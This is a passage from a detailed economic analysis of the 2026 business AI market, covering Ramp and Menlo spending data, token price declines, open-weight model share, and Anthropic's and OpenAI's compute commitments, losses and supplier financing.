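| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Both companies gained seven or eight percentage points between April and June but only one or two in the next four months. Such a sudden change for both suggests that Ramp revised its data or method, so the later rows are safer to compare with one another than with the earlier ones.

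This table counts a business that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays $2 million, but Ramp's spending figures show that the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Kharazian notes that many of these top businesses are technology and finance companies funded by venture capital. In October the typical company in this group spent $10,200 per employee on AI, equivalent to $122,000 a year. That was about 625 times the $16.32 per employee that the median business spent.

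Anthropic appears less dependent on large customers in data from YipitData, which also tracks spending. According to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, YipitData found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August. The two percentages may describe different sets of customers, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from the summer. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects such teams to rely on cheaper, faster models, so growth outside engineering may bring providers less revenue per token.

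Total AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65% in October. In November, spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2%, spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5%, and spending across all model providers rose by 0.6% (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). The fall at OpenAI is consistent with reports that its run rate had stopped growing.

Ramp's data fit Anthropic's accounts less well. Kharazian found that businesses' token spending on Anthropic rose 0.5% in October, when the company's run rate appears to have jumped. The extra revenue probably came from customers who are rare or absent in Ramp's data, such as foreign companies and large corporations. Ramp may also miss some customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, because they pay that company instead of Anthropic.

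Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Google and Microsoft distribute much of their AI in these ways. The index is therefore better for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI than for measuring either company's share of the whole market.

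### How quickly customers move

The market shares Menlo reports changed sharply in less than a year, but a provider can lose share without losing customers when the market is growing. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI rose 5.4 times between its two latest editions. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, Anthropic's sales rose 7.4 times and OpenAI's 6.2 times. Google's sales would have more than doubled even as its share fell from 21% to 9%, so the shares mainly reflect where new spending went.

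Most businesses have little need to drop a provider because they can use several at once. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Such a company can use a different provider for its next project without moving the previous one.

New sellers can also gain customers quickly. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, went from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in October alone. Kharazian (2026) reports in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reached 1% of businesses within a month of its release. These figures count paying customers, who may be spending very little to try a new product.

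### Open-weight models

Several Chinese developers and a few American ones release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Customers can run these models on their own machines or pay one of many competing companies to host them. Menlo found that open models' share of the tokens American businesses used rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

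Price explains the difference. 岳 gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. If open models process 19 million of every 100 million tokens, those tokens cost $2.47 and the other 81 million cost about $56.70. Open models therefore receive about 4% of the money.

The data company Databricks reports a much larger shift, with open-weight models' share of business token traffic in its index rising from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). At Menlo's prices, a 30.9% share of tokens would account for only 8% of spending, and a 50% share would account for 16%.

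Ramp finds still less spending on open models, about 1% of the total, excluding companies that run the models on their own machines. In June, only 5.8% of businesses that pay for AI used platforms offering access to hundreds of models, and 96.4% of those platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The platform users spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that pay for AI. Companies that try cheap models are therefore often among the providers' better customers.

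Some application makers have built products on Chinese models. Cursor based its Composer 2 coding model, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models in their services.

In late 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Chinese models handled 1% of businesses' API use. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, or 3.6% of all their spending on model access. Moonshot's Kimi models alone accounted for 61% of open-model spending.

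Chinese models look far more successful on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose among many models. According to *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026), they processed more tokens there than American models for 27 straight weeks up to 1 November 2026, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to provider revenue, however, because its users are developers who want to compare or combine models, and its rankings count tokens rather than dollars. It's also small in dollar terms. Menlo, which invests in OpenRouter, says agents use 130.9 trillion tokens a week on the platform, or 80% of the total. At the closed-model average of $0.70 per million tokens, all of OpenRouter's traffic would cost about $6 billion a year. The true amount must be lower because many of the tokens go to cheaper models.

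OpenRouter's traffic may also be unrepresentative of when and how people use AI. Menlo cites the growth of agent traffic on the platform as a sign that consumption no longer depends on the number of human users. Kharazian looked for the same change in Ramp's data but found that Sunday's share of weekly token use had fallen from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. Employees still seem to start and supervise most of the work, even if businesses use many agents.

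Open models may mainly affect prices. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what larger rivals can charge even on routes where the low-cost airlines carry few passengers. OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80% in late July, three days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, according to 许. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Moonshot, though it was also competing with Anthropic.

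### Falling token prices

The best measure of what customers pay is the effective price, which is total spending divided by the number of tokens. It can fall even when no provider changes its price list. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million for cached input (text the provider has recently processed and can reuse) and $25 per million for output. The table shows the cost of a million tokens for two hypothetical mixes of these three types.

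| Mix | Cached input | New input | Output | Effective price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 8% | 2% | $1.35 |
| Second | 95% | 4% | 1% | $0.93 |

The effective price is 31% lower in the second row, although the model and its list prices are the same. Moving work to a smaller model has a similar effect.

Ramp's effective price peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and fell 41% to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Menlo's September average for closed models was almost the same, at about $0.70. Kharazian reports that prices fell another 21% in the month to early November.

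The price of closed models rose before it fell. According to 岳, open models' average price fell by about two-thirds in the year to September 2026, which puts it at about $0.39 in September 2025. Open models had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending that month, which implies a closed-model price of about $0.75. On this rough calculation, closed models cost nearly as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, because the rise to March offset most of the later fall.

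Fortune (2026) gives separate prices for the two leading providers, based on Ramp's data. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's fell 22% to $0.90. Kharazian told the magazine that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that this advantage was "wearing down" as OpenAI used lower prices to win a growing share of tokens. The percentages imply that the price gap widened over those weeks, from Anthropic's tokens costing about 50% more than OpenAI's to almost 90% more.

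Ornn's index, which tracks what customers pay per token, shows different timing. It put Anthropic's price above $1.70 in mid-September, nearly double Ramp's figure, according to 许. Anthropic's price later fell to $0.83, while OpenAI's was $0.45. The indices probably cover different customers or count cached tokens differently, so changes within one index are more informative than comparisons between the two.

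Official price cuts appear to explain only part of the decline in Anthropic's effective price on Ramp. Anthropic attributed a $600 million revenue loss to lower prices and discounts, equal to about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Without that loss, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. A 22% price cut on two months of its metered sales would have reduced revenue by roughly $2.5 billion. Most of the decline therefore probably came from customers using cheaper models and more cached text, unless Ramp's customers received unusually large discounts.

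Customers have bought more tokens as prices fell, but not enough to raise spending much. In October the effective price fell 21% and total spending rose 1.65%, which implies that token use grew by about 29%. The price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price, was about 1.1. At an elasticity of 1, price cuts would leave spending unchanged, and providers would have to process more tokens for the same revenue. One month of data isn't enough to establish the elasticity, because new models and new users also affect demand.

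Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concludes from Ramp's data that customers are so sensitive to price that small increases lead them to use less or switch to cheaper models, 许 reports. Customers may be much more sensitive to the price of one provider's tokens than to the price of tokens in general. A provider that cuts prices alone can take customers from its rivals, but when all providers cut together, each keeps roughly the customers it had and earns less per token. Each provider can therefore have a good reason to cut prices even if the industry as a whole gains almost nothing.

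Goldman Sachs analysts see a related problem in the mix of models. They estimated in September that token demand had grown about 18 times since December 2025, while demand for the most profitable frontier models had grown only half as fast. Ramp's data are somewhat more encouraging for providers, with frontier models' share of spending rising from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. A typical business devotes 25% of its spending to these models in its first month of significant AI use and 64% by its twenty-first, so companies do not seem to learn to avoid expensive models as they gain experience.

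### Companies that limit their spending

Some heavy users have begun to control their bills. Microsoft cut its employees' use of Claude, which was projected to cost over $1 billion a year, by more than a third and directed them to its own GitHub Copilot, according to *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (Blake, 2026). The saving of at least $330 million is only about 0.4% of Anthropic's latest run rate. Microsoft is unusual in having a rival product to offer. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude by the spring, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*.

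A company can cap its bill by setting a limit for each engineer, but work may then stop halfway through the month. It can instead make a cheaper model the default and let employees request a better one when needed. Some businesses told Ramp that they have set such defaults for the whole company, and that standard models perform well enough and cost less. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September.

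Menlo's survey shows why finance departments want more control. Businesses in the survey spent on average about 2.5 times what they had planned to spend on AI, while the median business spent 1.2 times its plan, so a few companies must have gone far over budget. VentureBeat found that the share of businesses naming token costs as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September.

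Spending growth also slows as customers gain experience, even without a formal limit. Kharazian found that a typical business's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, which would multiply it almost 13 times. By the eighteenth month, growth has slowed to 6.8% a month, which would slightly more than double spending in a year. To keep growing at their earlier pace, providers need a steady supply of new customers, but Ramp's adoption figures are rising by only about one percentage point a month.

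### Whether concentration can last

Economies of scale favour a small number of providers, because a model costs the same to train whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Menlo estimates that companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models by September 2026, compared with $177 billion that businesses paid to use AI.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on model access and providers have half of it left after paying to run the models. If each provider needs $15 billion a year to keep its models competitive, the remaining $50 billion can support three providers. If a price war reduces that remainder to $30 billion, it can support two.

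A larger market does not necessarily support more firms. If revenue doubles and development costs stay at $15 billion, the market could support six providers instead of three. But the leaders can spend their extra income on better models, which forces everyone else to spend more too. If the cost of staying competitive also doubles, the market can still support only three. Economists call such costs endogenous sunk costs, because competition among the firms determines their size.

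Low switching costs have the opposite effect, because they make it easier for a new provider to win its rivals' customers. The evidence on whether switching costs are low is mixed. Wang and colleagues think they are rising, and found that many OpenAI customers still used older models because these worked well enough. Their firm owns OpenAI shares, so it benefits if customers stay. Yet Anthropic's share of spending rose from 12% to 55% in under three years, which would have been nearly impossible if an early lead had locked in later spending.

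The two forces can operate together. High development costs limit how many companies can offer a leading model, while customers' freedom to choose determines which of those companies leads. This would explain why Menlo's figures show high concentration in both 2023, when OpenAI led, and 2026, when Anthropic did. According to 岳, Menlo partner Deedy Das similarly thinks the difficulty of building frontier models gives the top laboratories a large advantage, but that none of them can expect to lead permanently.

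High concentration therefore does not guarantee high profits, because a few sellers can still compete fiercely on price when customers already have accounts with several of them. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders cover the difference. If so, the market could become more concentrated than today's prices suggest, because some sellers would have to leave or charge more once lenders stopped covering their losses.

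Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to become a third major competitor and put more pressure on prices, partly because it has so much computing capacity of its own. This would probably affect prices more than the concentration index. If SpaceXAI took ten percentage points of spending from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI, the index would fall from about 4,070 to 2,950, slightly above its level in late 2025.

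## Contracts and costs: what the providers owe

A business that pays for Claude by the token can cut its bill within days, but Anthropic reserves computing capacity years ahead, often on take-or-pay terms. OpenAI's plans are similar in kind and scale.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Rijo reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases when it amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of the total, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from an amendment eight days later, which the table uses.

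| When due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

About half of the total is due before 2031. Anthropic's computing costs were running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the average amount due per year from late 2027 to 2030 is about three times that.

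Press reports in October gave lower totals because the first public version of the prospectus left the overall figure blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

The three largest cloud companies account for $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion. Sean (2026) sets out the terms in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

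| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Same, and Anthropic can cancel only for a serious breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

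Anthropic also expects to pay Google $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPUs (Google's AI chips) between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's table of obligations excludes this amount, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

Some agreements are much easier to cancel. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic is committed to only $3.75 billion at a time.

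### What customers have promised in return

Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of June, Kahn reports. This figure, known in accounting as remaining performance obligations, equals about two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. If it grew as fast as revenue did that quarter, it reached about $16 billion by the end of September, less than 25% of what Anthropic owed over the following twelve months.

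The rest of the money has to come from customers who have not committed to spending anything, many of whom can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which shifts some of the risk to those businesses.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $67.8 billion, slightly less than the year's $69.8 billion in obligations. That revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and the cloud companies' cut. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, however, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September, about twice the year's obligations. It then raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

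Customers have reasons to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling companies' concern about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Microsoft decided to cut its employees' use of Claude by more than a third, which shows how quickly a large customer can act.

### What computing costs Anthropic now

Press reports of Anthropic's computing costs disagree because they use different lines of its financial accounts. The broadest line, compute and infrastructure expense, covers research, training new models and serving customers. It came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The research firm Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

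Kahn also reports that in the first half the company spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The second figure cannot be right as labelled, because it is larger than the company's total computing and infrastructure expense for the period. It is probably the entire research and development budget, including researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion is mostly computing, roughly $6.5 billion of the half-year's computing expense went to research and other uses that bring in no immediate revenue.

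The table uses the broad measure throughout. Some quarterly amounts come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Period | Revenue | Computing expense | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | about $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 | not available |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
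| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

In October Kahn reported that Anthropic earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing. That was true of the second quarter, but not of the third quarter or of the first half as a whole, when it earned $1.82.

Anthropic's revenue was about thirteen times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while its computing expense was 4.3 times as high. In the latest quarter, however, computing expense grew faster than revenue, rising 77% while revenue rose 47%. Its computing expense rose by about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue it added.

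### A small operating loss and a large net loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the company's own adjusted margin, which excludes both these charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. On $17.0 billion of revenue, that fall equals about $0.7 billion.

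The $5.0 billion is harder to adjust for, because Anthropic needed that capacity and would have paid something for it under any contract. Only the extra cost of renting at short notice is unusual, and the company has called that cost significant without giving an amount. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than capacity under a long contract, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. Removing that alone would turn the quarter's loss into a profit of $1.1 billion.

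Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. If the shares triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion and may have to record a $2 billion loss, although it has not paid out that money. Existing shareholders bear the cost later, when the investor converts the note and gets a larger part of the company than $1 billion would then buy.

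The first half of 2026 had the same pattern on a larger scale, with a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of only $0.7 billion. Neither net loss is a useful guide to whether Anthropic can pay for its computing capacity. Its operating cash flow, which excludes equipment purchases, was $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from negative $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra.

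### Why Anthropic buys so far ahead

Anthropic's main argument for long contracts is that they are cheaper, and its third-quarter results support this. Short-term rental made up about half of the quarter's computing expense and was the main reason the adjusted margin fell. Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, as it comes into service.

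Waiting to secure capacity is also risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that customers could go to competitors if the company had too little capacity. He also said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. Outsiders cannot check this claim without knowing what growth the low case assumes. Amodei also made it before Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google and Amazon, in March and April 2026.

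A long contract protects Anthropic against rising rental prices but exposes it to falling ones. If chips become cheaper or too many companies build data centres, a competitor that waited could rent the same capacity for less and undercut Anthropic's token prices. Anthropic would then earn less per token while still paying its suppliers the contracted price.

### If growth halves

To see how the fixed commitments would affect Anthropic if sales fell short, suppose it expects revenue to grow 60% a year from its October run rate of $81 billion, but revenue grows only 30% a year. Computing commitments stay at the averages given earlier. All other costs equal a third of revenue, as they did in the third quarter excluding the donation charges. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

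| Year from autumn 2026 | Commitments due | Revenue, 60% growth | Surplus or shortfall | Revenue, 30% growth | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71 | 103 | –2 | 93 | –9 |
| Second | 117 | 165 | –7 | 120 | –37 |
| Third | 117 | 265 | +59 | 157 | –13 |
| Fourth | 117 | 424 | +165 | 203 | +18 |

At 60% revenue growth, Anthropic roughly breaks even for two years and then makes a large surplus. At 30%, its shortfalls total $59 billion over three years, and in the second year its computing commitments equal 97% of its revenue. It could cover these shortfalls from the $146.6 billion it had in September, even without the money from its share sale. If revenue stopped growing, the shortfalls would reach $143 billion after three years and use up nearly all of the $146.6 billion.

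The faster case almost certainly understates Anthropic's costs, because serving $424 billion of demand would take more computing capacity than the company has reserved. The slower case may also be too favourable, because a company whose sales disappointed would probably have to cut prices. The actual payments are unlikely to be level from the second year onwards. If more of them fall in 2029 and 2030, Anthropic has longer to increase its revenue enough to cover them.

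On these assumptions, Anthropic could therefore survive growing half as much as planned, but it would depend on its savings or new investors for about three years.

### OpenAI's costs and plans

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron (2026), who saw the audited accounts, reports these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The table shows how much of each cost OpenAI owed to Microsoft.

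| Cost in 2025 | Total | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| All costs | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

Microsoft's part alone was larger than OpenAI's revenue. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion for research and development was most likely for training models. OpenAI's other large costs are harder to cut than they look, because a provider that stops training new models may soon lose customers to competitors that continue.

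OpenAI's net loss, like Anthropic's, was larger than its operating loss and came mostly from revaluing financial instruments. OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants in the year it converted to a for-profit structure. Its net loss was $38.53 billion after it assigned part of the resulting loss to other investors in the group.

OpenAI's costs grew more slowly than its revenue. It spent $3.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. But its plans require far more computing capacity. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030 and projected more than $280 billion in revenue that year. It had raised both figures by July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), when a presentation prepared for a computing deal projected spending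 of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Part of the increase in spending may come from the wider category, since the February figure did not explicitly include infrastructure.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 77% a year to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At that steady rate, the company would take in about $760 billion over the five years, $96 billion less than it plans to spend on computing and infrastructure alone. The 2030 target equals almost a quarter of what Gartner expects the world to spend on software in 2026.

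OpenAI expects investors and lenders to cover the difference. In May, it forecast that its cash burn (what it spends beyond what it takes in) would total about $305 billion between 2026 and 2030. In July, it lowered that forecast to about $278 billion. Stan explains that the forecast could fall while planned spending rose because partners finance much of the construction. A higher revenue forecast would also lower the expected burn.

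OpenAI is now on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier projection, which implies that projection was about $25 billion. The increase came in the same months that OpenAI's revenue run rate stopped growing.

OpenAI's $856 billion is a five-year spending plan, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion is the total of signed contracts that run until 2045, so the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI may be able to scale back the parts of its plan that are not yet under contract. Anthropic's signed commitments to the end of 2030, roughly the period OpenAI's plan covers, come to $451.6 billion.

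### Suppliers that depend on two customers

If either provider failed to pay, the cloud companies would bear the loss first. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes The Information's finding that contracts involving the two providers make up more than half of the $2 trillion backlog at the major cloud companies. The estimated shares for the four largest are all close to half. The backlog figures in the table are mostly more recent than the estimated shares, so the two columns should not be multiplied.

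| Cloud company | Share of backlog from OpenAI and Anthropic | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 54%, from OpenAI alone | $664 billion, September 2026 |
| Amazon | 51% | $578 billion, September 2026 |
| Microsoft | 49% | $678 billion, June 2026 |
| Google | 43% | $462 billion, early 2026 |

Oracle's total comes from Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*, and Microsoft's from the investor Tunguz. The estimate for Google seems to rest on a single reported deal. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic May Account for 40% of Alphabet's $462B Cloud Backlog* divides the $200 billion that Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend by Google's backlog, which gives 43%. The prospectus now shows a binding minimum of $121.3 billion, not counting the later TPU purchases, so Anthropic's binding share may be smaller.

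Amazon's share has probably changed too. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is 19% of the September backlog, so OpenAI would have to account for another 32%, or about $185 billion, for the estimate to still hold.

A backlog becomes revenue only when the cloud company delivers the capacity. If the AI provider then cannot pay, the cloud company still has the data centre and can rent it to someone else, but at the going market rate. The Information has reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips, which would make a replacement tenant less profitable.

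Oracle is the most exposed of the four, because it is much smaller than the others and depends on OpenAI for about half its backlog. Tunguz reports that the rating agency S&P has cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk and named OpenAI as a central risk. A lower rating usually makes borrowing more expensive, so depending on OpenAI can cost Oracle money even if OpenAI pays every bill.

Some newer suppliers have far less other business to fall back on. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the providers' largest commitments with the suppliers' yearly revenue. The commitment was 9.9 times yearly revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale, a data centre company whose value depends almost entirely on one contract.

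Investors already treat news about OpenAI as news about its suppliers. On 8 October, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's run rate was near $50 billion rather than $70 billion, shares fell 8% at the cloud company CoreWeave, 6% at Oracle and 3% at Nvidia. Most of the difference came from booking revenue net instead of gross, so sales had not suddenly fallen. Other news may have contributed, but the episode suggests that shareholders might react strongly to a real drop in OpenAI's sales.

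### Suppliers that fund their own sales

Several suppliers have also funded the providers' purchases from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a provider, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company gets its cash back, owns shares in the provider, and records $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Critics call this circular financing. Makers of aircraft and machinery have long lent money to their buyers similarly, and it works if the buyer eventually earns enough from its own customers.

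Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow at about the time it has new bills to pay. In Anthropic's $65 billion funding round of May 2026, $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had already promised the money, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that was one of the round's leaders. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested.

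*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes of Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's TPUs, pay Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic can therefore use the chips now and pay later, but at 9% a year, $10 billion borrowed this way grows to $15.4 billion after five years.

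Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which outside lenders would fund a separate company to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' later resale value. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would depend on the value of the used chips and on Broadcom, whose own sales would probably be falling at the same time. Nvidia has a similar role at OpenAI, where it guarantees data centre leases and finances chip purchases, according to Tunguz.

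These investments affect the suppliers' reported profits as well as their sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's net income was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that its results included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, which Amazon attributed mainly to its stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic's convertible notes rise in value, Anthropic records a loss, and the company that holds the notes can record part of the same rise as a profit. Neither entry represents money from a customer, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse Amazon's gain.

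In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion, well above its computing expense of $18.8 billion. Its customers were therefore paying for the computing it used, and its suppliers' money mattered mainly for future capacity. OpenAI needed outside money to operate in 2025, when its costs were 2.6 times its revenue.

A provider may also get less funding from its suppliers when it most needs the money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If Google does this and Anthropic misses the targets, Anthropic could lose access to that money and still owe Google the $121.3 billion minimum.

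## Break-even models: how much revenue the investment needs

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, about eight times the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to book that year. The investment could still pay off, because the assets last for years and much of the capacity serves other customers.

### What the largest builders spend

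In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collects the companies' spending plans for 2026 and their hints about 2027. The table adds their spending in 2025 and Oracle's figures, which cover financial years ending in May.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | "increase significantly" |
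| Microsoft | about $118 billion | about $170 billion | no amount given |
| Meta | $70 billion to $72 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | no amount given |
| These four together | about $408 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion | about $1 trillion, by Fitzgerald's estimate |
| Oracle | $21.2 billion | about $50 billion, as planned in December 2025 | not available |

Amazon's 2025 figure comes from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Alphabet's comes from a brief market report, *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. It fits the company's own forecast of $91 billion to $93 billion, reported in Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). Meta's figure is its October 2025 forecast, as reported in *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses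 for 2026* (2025). Microsoft's is the sum of four quarters, because its financial year ends in June.

Most of these companies raised their spending plans during 2026. Alphabet began the year expecting to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, and had added $20 billion by July. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity. 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth. The same outlet reported in September that Morgan Stanley expected cloud companies worldwide to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027.

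The builders can no longer pay for all of this from their existing businesses. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash their operations bring in minus capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion, although its operations brought in $168.3 billion (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's free cash flow was also negative that quarter, while Microsoft's stayed positive.

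Capital expenditure can overstate or understate AI investment. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. The totals can also miss data centres that a company rents. Meta will fund 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas and lease the buildings, with the leases starting in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, on top of $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

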